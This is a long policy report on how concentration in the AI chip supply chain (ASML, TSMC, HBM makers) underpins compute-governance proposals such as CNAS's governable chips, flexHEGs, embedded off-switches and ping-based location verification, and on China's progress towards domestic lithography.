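# How AI safety proposals depend on a concentrated chip supply chain

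## The AI chip supply chain and how long its concentration may last

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors specialised for training and running large AI models. Their supply chain runs through companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. At several steps, only one to three firms in the world can do the most advanced work. These steps are chokepoints, because the few firms that can perform them can control what passes through.

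Many proposals for governing advanced AI rely on these chokepoints. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, proposed building governance features into the chips. Other researchers have designed ways to verify where exported chips are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has drafted a treaty that would limit AI training by tracking chips. All of these proposals get harder to enforce as more companies in more countries learn to make AI chips.

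### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Its market share depends on what is measured. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for data centre GPUs, the type of processor most AI developers buy, at over 90%. Its share of the computing power of all AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves, is over 60%, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026).

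A foundry, meaning a company that manufactures chips designed by others, turns the design into silicon by printing patterns onto wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells the machines. Each contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, as AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* recounts. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for the previous generation of machines, which use immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. By exposing the same wafer several times, a foundry can use immersion DUV to make chips down to the "7 nm" generation. (The figure is now only a label. Smaller means more advanced.)

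TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest foundry, with a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). These numbers cover old and simple chips as well as new ones, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of more advanced chips, 10 nm and below, at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the remaining 10%.

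The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough. Three companies make HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the bottleneck moved from packaging in early 2025 to memory later that year, and projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Phones and PCs use most of the remaining wafers, so an AI company that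 needs more can outbid a phone maker, but there are few buyers in other industries to outbid for HBM.

Finished chips go mostly to a few buyers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, measured in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one Nvidia H100). This concentration differs from those earlier in the supply chain because it rests on money. Anyone who can buy the chips and the electricity can build a data centre, but money alone has not produced a company that can match ASML.

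### The case for governing computing power

Sastry and colleagues wrote the standard account of why the concentrated chip supply chain matters for AI policy. The 19 authors included the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge. They start from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms can be copied, so governments usually fail when they try to restrict them, as the United States did with the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute has four properties that make it easier to govern.

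Computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Few firms make the chips, which strengthens the other three properties. For example, a regulator can start tracing chips from a short list of sellers.

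The paper also lists ways the case could fail. Owners could hide data centres underground or inside other industrial sites, and developers could spread training over many smaller ones. Better algorithms could reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. The most relevant problem here is decoupling. A country that fears the chokepoint has a reason to build its own supply chain, so using the chokepoint may weaken it. The authors disagreed about which uses, if any, they would support.

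Two groups have used this argument for different purposes. AI safety researchers, including MIRI's Technical Governance Team, fear that developers will lose control of very capable AI systems, and they want a way to restrain American companies as well as foreign ones. National security analysts at CNAS, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mainly want to preserve the American lead over China and keep the best chips from the Chinese military. The two groups often propose similar technical measures despite their different politics, because a chip that doesn't work for unlicensed users could serve either purpose.

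A concentrated supply chain makes three kinds of control possible. The first is *requiring* every chip to carry a feature, such as a secure module that reports how the owner uses the chip. A rule for Nvidia and a handful of other designers would cover most new AI chips. The second is *denying* someone chips, or the machines and memory for making them, as American export controls do to China. The third is *counting* chips by recording them as they are made, so that inspectors can later ask where each one went.

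The concentration of chip production could weaken in two ways. Production might spread among the United States and its allies, which would make the safety proposals somewhat harder to carry out. If Samsung took half of TSMC's AI business, for example, a government that wanted a feature in every chip would have to negotiate with two companies, both in friendly countries. Production might also develop outside the reach of the United States and its allies, which would put part of the world's chips beyond the proposals. The US government cannot impose requirements on a Chinese foundry that uses Chinese-made machines, and it cannot count the foundry's output unless the Chinese government agrees.

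### Little sign of spread among allies

Foundry production is, if anything, becoming more concentrated. 蘇 reports that Samsung won new orders for advanced work in the second quarter of 2026 but still lost market share because its rivals grew faster. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) cites supply chain sources who found TSMC increasingly open about the bargaining power its lead brings. Would-be competitors, such as Elon Musk's Terafab project, do not yet appear in the market figures.

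Memory already has three suppliers, and the shortage is bringing money to the firms that control the chokepoint. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI. In lithography, the American start-up xLight is building a particle accelerator to generate EUV light, but the light would feed ASML's machines, so xLight's success would not displace ASML. The allied part of the chain therefore looks stable for the next few years.

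### What China can make now

China already makes AI chips in quantity without EUV machines. ASML has never delivered one there, because the United States pressed the Dutch government to block a sale in 2019 and export controls have kept the machines out since. But China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project, and can still buy one older immersion model. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would end sales of that model. SMIC uses DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

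Huawei aimed to produce roughly 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC makes them on its 7 nm-class N+3 process. TSMC began production at 7 nm in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* described an earlier plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, or single pieces of silicon, in 2026. The two numbers need not conflict, because one finished processor can hold several dies and the 1.6 million included existing stock.

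Estimates of how much more SMIC could make vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called that conservative. It calculated that if SMIC gave all of this capacity to Ascend, output would reach tens of millions of dies a year. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims for 100,000 wafers a month after a two-year expansion and 500,000 by 2030. The number of working chips also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. SMIC is pushing DUV machines past what ASML built them for, and its yields are often low and inconsistent, according to American Affairs. At its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward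 again*).

If SMIC has close to the capacity SemiAnalysis estimates, something other than wafer supply is limiting Huawei, and memory is a likely candidate. China used to buy its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad. Epoch AI found that Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American controls closed that market. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is three to four years behind the global leaders, and Chinese processor manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). Huawei has turned to its own memory, which The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists among the ways the company hopes to narrow the gap.

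Chinese lithography is further off. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), Reuters reported in late 2025 that a state-backed project had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it has not made a working chip. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, one component of such a machine. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main remaining problems. Immersion DUV is further along. A Chinese company has begun series production and plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

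### When China might do without ASML

Forecasts of Chinese lithography range over more than a decade, partly because the forecasters have different milestones in mind.

| Forecast | Domestic immersion DUV | Domestic EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese official target, in James | | Working chips by 2028 |
| Reuters' sources on the project, in James | | Working chips by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026, in AI Futures Project | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
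| The bank UBS, 2026, in TrendForce | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm chipmaking in the mid-2030s | Large-scale 5 nm chipmaking in the late 2030s |

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is the only one of these to show its working in detail. It bases its estimates on ASML's history, using two methods. The first uses the industry's overall timeline, in which 23 years passed between the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's use of EUV to make 5 nm chips in 2020. Adding 23 years to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021 gives 2038 or 2044. The second method compares machines. If China's 2025 prototype resembles what ASML was demonstrating in 2006 or 2008, another 12 to 14 years of work gives 2037 to 2039. For immersion DUV, the two methods give 2032 to 2038 and 2033 to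 2036, respectively.

The paper acknowledges that its dates come from one company, ASML, and offers them as a starting point to adjust. China can skip dead ends because it knows that tin droplets worked as the fuel for the light source and that xenon did not. It has also hired former ASML engineers, taken parts from older ASML machines and hacked the company more than once. AI tools may speed up the software and simulation work, though the paper treats the size of the speedup as a large unknown. But ASML could rely on suppliers such as Zeiss that already led the world in their fields, and on TSMC as a testing partner. Chinese toolmakers have weaker suppliers and testing partners, and Chinese firms have barely begun work on EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

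The fast and slow forecasts are closer than they look. ASML's machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel's forecast of 2030 is compatible with no commercial EUV production before the late 2030s, as a few working chips in 2028 would be. Chinese developers' promises also warrant some scepticism. Langdao Silex expects to commercialise its light source in three to five years, but experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade. They pointed out that such announcements help to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are futile.

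For the proposals that depend on chips, the date when China can build its own immersion DUV machines probably matters more than the date when it can build EUV machines. EUV would let China make better chips, but on most of these forecasts domestic DUV machines arrive years earlier, and they would let China make many more of the 7 nm chips it already makes without relying on foreign suppliers that could refuse to sell.

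### Do export controls slow China or speed it up?

Those who think the controls work point to the gap in performance and volume. Epoch AI argues that the gap will not close this decade even if Huawei delivers its whole roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. Huawei's main hope for closing it is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuitry to get the density of a more advanced process. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship its own stacked chips two years earlier, on a far denser process that Huawei cannot buy.

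The opposing view is that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it lacked. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 and says that trade restrictions have sped up the development of a domestic supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* uses a somewhat different measure, putting Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI server market at 41% in 2025. The newsletter AI Central blames American inconsistency, arguing that each time Washington revoked and restored access, Chinese planners learned not to count on it. When the Commerce Department made limited sales of Nvidia's H200 possible in January 2026, buyers held back because they could not judge the odds of approval, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export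 Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack*.

Market share is weak evidence here because a domestic supplier will win most of a market that its strongest competitor can barely enter, whatever the quality of its chips. Beijing has also been restricting H200 imports. The tools in Chinese factories are better evidence. YMTC, a Chinese flash memory maker, got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted exports to it in 2022. TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards plants with mostly Chinese tools. The same process is at an earlier stage in lithography. Chinese chipmakers long refused to risk production on domestic machines while they could buy ASML's, and AI Futures Project expects the loss of that option to push them into the testing that domestic machines need.

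China sought self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls. It founded its first big lithography company, SMEE, in 2002 and launched its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015. The controls made Chinese firms more willing to buy from each other, but the effect varies by manufacturing step. Substitution has been quick in etching, deposition and cleaning, where usable Chinese tools already existed. In EUV, China has built one prototype and produced no chips after seven years without access. Nobody can observe how far China would have come with free access to ASML, so the net effect is a matter of judgement. But the pattern suggests that the controls are leaving China with many fewer chips in the 2020s while making it more likely that immersion DUV will stop being a chokepoint in the 2030s.

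## The CNAS proposal to build governance into chips

Export controls apply when a chip is sold. Once the chip has left the country, officials can do little to find out who is using it or to stop them. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed moving part of the enforcement into the chip itself. Their CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, written with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an early plan for hardware-enabled governance, which means using features of chips or attached equipment to enforce or verify rules on AI.

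*Secure, Governable Chips* addresses American national security officials. It argues that export controls have to be very broad to work, and that this breadth hurts American chip firms, alienates partner countries and risks the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains. A chip that enforces the rules wherever it is would let Washington restrict particular users instead of whole countries.

### How a governed chip would work

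The plan centres on a security module, a hardened circuit on every high-performance data centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip is running valid, up-to-date firmware, the low-level code that operates the hardware. It can also check for an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either is out of date, the module blocks the chip from operating. A smuggled chip would therefore stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. The firmware check also means that when someone finds a security flaw, owners have to install the repaired version.

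The module also supports remote attestation, which is cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running, sent over a network. The user runs the work inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor. The hardware can then generate proof of a fact about that work, such as how much computation or which dataset a training run used, and a regulator can check the proof without seeing the data. If a user refuses a legally required check, the regulator can decline to renew the licence.

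Companies already use much of this technology. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it, so CNAS considers three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to interfere with the chip. A covertly adversarial owner might cheat but does not want to be caught. Tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves lasting traces, can deter such an owner if inspectors visit occasionally. An openly adversarial owner does not care about being caught, so the hardware has to be tamper-proof, so that interference fails.

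CNAS proposes introducing the protections in stages. For chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, chip firms would start with a firmware update that ties an early form of operating licence to the export licence. They would then make the devices tamper-evident, and harden later generations until inspections became less necessary.

The report recommends that the White House set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data centre AI chips. It also proposes that the Commerce Department reward chip firms with market access instead of money. For example, if firms built a specified set of security features, the department would promise to treat lower-risk Chinese customers more leniently or not to extend controls to new countries. This only works while the controls are strict, because a government that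 relaxes them for other reasons has less to offer. Other recommendations include prizes for finding security flaws, export licences that vary with a chip's security, and talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

### How many chips the allies could cover

The CNAS plan depends on governments being able to require the mechanisms. CNAS argues that because a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, only those countries would have to agree for every cutting-edge chip to carry them. Belfield (2025) relies on the same concentration in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would first register chips, then audit their movements, and require on-chip features last, because those take longest to develop. Belfield expects the concentration to last for the foreseeable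 future, since it took decades and trillions of dollars to build. The requirement would also leave most of the electronics industry unaffected, because high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

The premise holds for the most advanced chips, but it already fails for Huawei's Ascend processors, which are less advanced but still useful for AI. How much this matters depends on the module's purpose. To enforce its own export controls, the United States needs the module only in the chips its companies sell, provided foreign buyers still want them. An international limit on AI training would also have to cover Chinese chips, which would carry the module only if the Chinese government required it.

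### Two later designs

Aarne went on to work on a more ambitious system with researchers whose main concern is AI safety. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a device called the flexHEG that rival governments could all trust. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect all the data and instructions that pass. It can count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run and combine its count with those from other devices. A developer could then prove that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact figure.

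If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also disable the AI chip permanently. The guarantee processor can enforce rules as well as check claims. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could set those rules.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They have also scaled back the original idea. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) presented the devices as a way to avoid chip registries and human inspections, both of which CNAS considers necessary in some form. The later report judged fully automatic checking on the device unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

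In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) separately proposes an off-switch made of thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across the chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. This makes physical attacks laborious, whereas a conventional security module gives attackers a single target. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authorising body, which returns a licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the licence and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Petrie chose this licensing arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden and disconnected from the internet.

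The blocks take up little space. The circuit that checks a licence needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and then do the same on the next chip. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that the transistor budget is tight once designers add the usual defences against physical attack. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate chip layout and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

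### What companies have built

Nvidia's H100 already has secret keys set at manufacture, a check that its firmware is genuine, and remote attestation. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud provider, and they give little protection against an owner who attacks the hardware. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that attestation worked only for jobs on a single GPU, while a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would go further.

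Published descriptions of the security hardware in AI chips differ but are compatible. A Wired article excerpted by CNAS (2024) said that Nvidia's training chips come with secure cryptographic modules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that leading AI chips lack a region devoted only to security, and that Nvidia uses a processor that also handles other tasks. The security experts interviewed for the 2025 paper often said that a dedicated module would be safer, because a simpler circuit is easier to secure.

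Working demonstrations have been modest. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict who could run an AI model. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured a flexHEG or an embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

Almost three years have passed since CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the gaps in as little as 18 months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than engineering, and commercial incentives support this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a firm that tightens the security of an on-chip mechanism may have to delay or redesign the whole AI chip. American legislators have not required adoption either. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, focuses on locating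 chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, its text cannot be read to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

### Privacy and sovereignty

Companies worry that a chip that reports on its own use could reveal trade secrets, and civil libertarians worry about surveillance. The designers reply that the hardware confirms a specific claim made by the user, so nobody has to watch the work. This only reduces the problem, because the hardware can prove less when it reveals less. Even Petrie's off-switch, which reports nothing about the work, sends out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers with each request. If a data centre is deliberately cut off from outside networks, its operator might suspect that those numbers conceal other information.

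The sovereignty objection is harder to answer, because whoever issues operating licences can shut down data centres in other countries, and today that would mostly be the United States. Petrie and colleagues would let a group of governments share the power to issue licences, so that no single country could switch off another's chips. Ansari considers this promising but notes that nobody has worked it out in detail.

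Shared control would also leave China unsure whether the chips it received matched the published design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during manufacture, and recommends several layers of checks carried out by neutral bodies.

These objections bear on CNAS's hope of avoiding de-Americanization. A buyer whom export controls now exclude would be better off with a chip with a licence than with no chip, but a buyer who can already purchase Nvidia's chips freely would see the licence as a new risk and a reason to look at Huawei's. O'Gara and colleagues answer that the alternative may be broader controls. If Washington worries about smuggling through a third country, it might restrict sales to that country altogether, whereas chips that it could locate and deactivate would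 let the sales continue. According to a follow-up from CNAS (2024), the controls had grown by December 2024 to cover all chips with advanced high-bandwidth memory, and officials were considering limits on cloud access. On-chip mechanisms therefore seem more likely to keep foreign buyers if Washington offers them in exchange for looser controls than if it adds them to the existing ones.

### How long it would take

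CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. According to Ansari, who cites the CNAS report, it would then take another four years for enough chips to carry the mechanisms. If the work began in January 2027, the first suitable chips would be ready between July 2028 and January 2031, and they would become widespread between July 2032 and January 2035.

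Others expect faster results, particularly from methods that do not need a new chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter times for new chips and also estimates how long it would take to fit existing chips with a secure processor and enclosure. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, considers a licence that needs only new firmware, and roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version.

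| Estimate | Method | Time needed | Result of a January 2027 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with the deployment time Ansari cites | New chips | 5.5 to 8 years | July 2032 to January 2035 |
| Petrie and Aarne | New chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Autumn 2030 to late 2034 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New chips | 2 to 5 years | January 2029 to January 2032 |
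| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Additions to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| Petrie (2024) | Firmware, development only | 3 to 6 months | April to July 2027 |

The faster methods give up some security. Firmware relies on the chip's existing protection, and an attacker may find it easier to separate an added component from the chip than a built-in one. Both firmware and built-in hardware need the chip designers' help.

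### Is the window closing?

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Cloud providers' billing records, export controls and physical inspections are "currently deployable". Chip registries and software-based location checks are "near-term". On-chip counting of FLOP, flexHEGs and off-switches "require R&D", and a system in which several governments must cryptographically approve a training run is "speculative". Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature, and that chipmaking may become less concentrated before they are ready.

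The claim about maturity is only partly right. Ansari also rates inspections, power monitoring and chip registries highly for treaty use, and all of them are deployable or nearly so. There is not yet a way to learn what a chip has computed without exposing the developer's secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology. It concluded that, given a serious effort, they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, partly by installing special-purpose verification hardware there. A treaty would therefore not have to wait for a new generation of AI chips.

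The claim about timing depends on when the chip supply chain stops being concentrated. Ansari puts this at about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one, but cites no source for either date. The choice of date determines whether the rollout would finish in time, because on the CNAS timetable even the fastest rollout would barely finish by 2032, while the slowest would finish a year before 2036.

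The supply chain is becoming less concentrated at different times for different chips, so no single date marks the end of the allies' control. China already makes less advanced chips outside that control and may make many more in the 2030s. In the more detailed forecasts, however, the allies keep control of chips that need EUV until the late 2030s, after even the slowest rollout in the table. The share of the world's AI chips that an allied requirement could cover is therefore more likely to shrink gradually than to collapse in a particular year.

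The growing stock of ordinary chips is a better reason to hurry. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the capacity installed without the new mechanisms would grow about sixfold between January 2027 and July 2028, the earliest date CNAS estimates for suitable chips. By January 2031, the latest date, it would have grown more than a hundredfold. Growth may well slow before then because, as Petrie and Aarne note, AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. But even at a slower pace, many data centres would fill with chips that only firmware or added hardware could bring under the rules.

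## Verifying where exported chips are

The CNAS module would stop a smuggled chip from working. Location verification is a more modest proposal that would check whether a chip is in the location its owner reported or its export licence lists, and leave investigators to follow up if it isn't. It probably needs no new hardware, and Congress may soon require it. Most of its supporters are national security analysts who want the export controls to work, though AI safety advocates at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund back it too.

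### How chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers still moved more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. American police get few chances to intercept the chips because the American companies that design them have them made abroad. The chips also tend to pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of these can divert them.

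Some known cases of chip diversion are very large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities are another route for diverted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

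Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled, because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have found. The total is twice the known number if investigators have found half of the smuggled chips, and ten times that number if they have found a tenth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an early CNAS estimate of 100,000 chips for a single year, with a range from tens of thousands to one million.

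### Timing a signed reply

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips because satellite signals are weak inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends measuring communication delays. In the simplest version, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

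Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel out and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is within about 100*t* km of the landmark. Radio and laser signals can travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150*t* km.

Suppose a company claims to keep its chips in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives a reply from one of them in 6 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 km away if the signal travelled by fibre, or 900 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre and 17 by any means. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, however, the fibre limit is 3,000 km. That radius includes Shenzhen and much of Southeast Asia as well as Singapore, so the reply does not show which country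 the chip is in.

Replies are often slow even when a chip's owner is honest, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a signal between Shanghai and Osaka, about 1,360 km apart, could take 7 milliseconds by direct fibre, but the measured one-way time was 24. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as the one to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. So although a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, a slow one only gives officials a reason to look more closely.

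Landmarks have to be close to the data centres so that chips that are where their owners say they are can pass the check. IAPS suggests a few landmarks in each region far from China and Russia, such as North America and Western Europe, and one for each major city or subregion in places like East Asia. It estimates that several dozen would cover the world and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both estimates are small compared with the sum involved in the Supermicro case alone.

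### How a smuggler could cheat

A smuggler can easily slow a reply down, but this only makes the chip look further away. Speeding a reply up is harder, but IAPS worries that smugglers could do it by leasing "dark fibre", private lines that avoid the detours and congestion of the ordinary internet. This could fool a system that converts time to distance using typical internet speeds, but not one that applies the 100*t* limit, because the light still has to cover the distance.

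A laser or radio link could carry signals faster than fibre. The landmark's operator can respond by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but then more honest owners' chips fail the test. In IAPS's example, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka quickly enough to show that it is at most 933 km away, which rules out China. Under the stricter assumption, the same reply time allows a distance of 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. IAPS thinks that more than half of honest owners' chips might fail the stricter test with ordinary connections. Borders cause a similar problem. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

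Stealing a chip's secret key would help an attacker more than speeding up the signal. With the key, an ordinary computer next to the landmark can answer for a chip in China, and the timing will look correct. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

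Pings also reveal little about a chip that is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. It suggests using pings as a first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong.

### The CSET study

In September 2026, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The study compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

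The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The study describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than IAPS's estimate of under $1 million.

CSET prefers a centralised design, in which a single body would know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and would report any that were elsewhere. That body could be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, or the chip designers, or a trusted third party. Whichever it is, CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, companies could choose their own verification method. After a trial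 period, BIS could make one or more methods compulsory.

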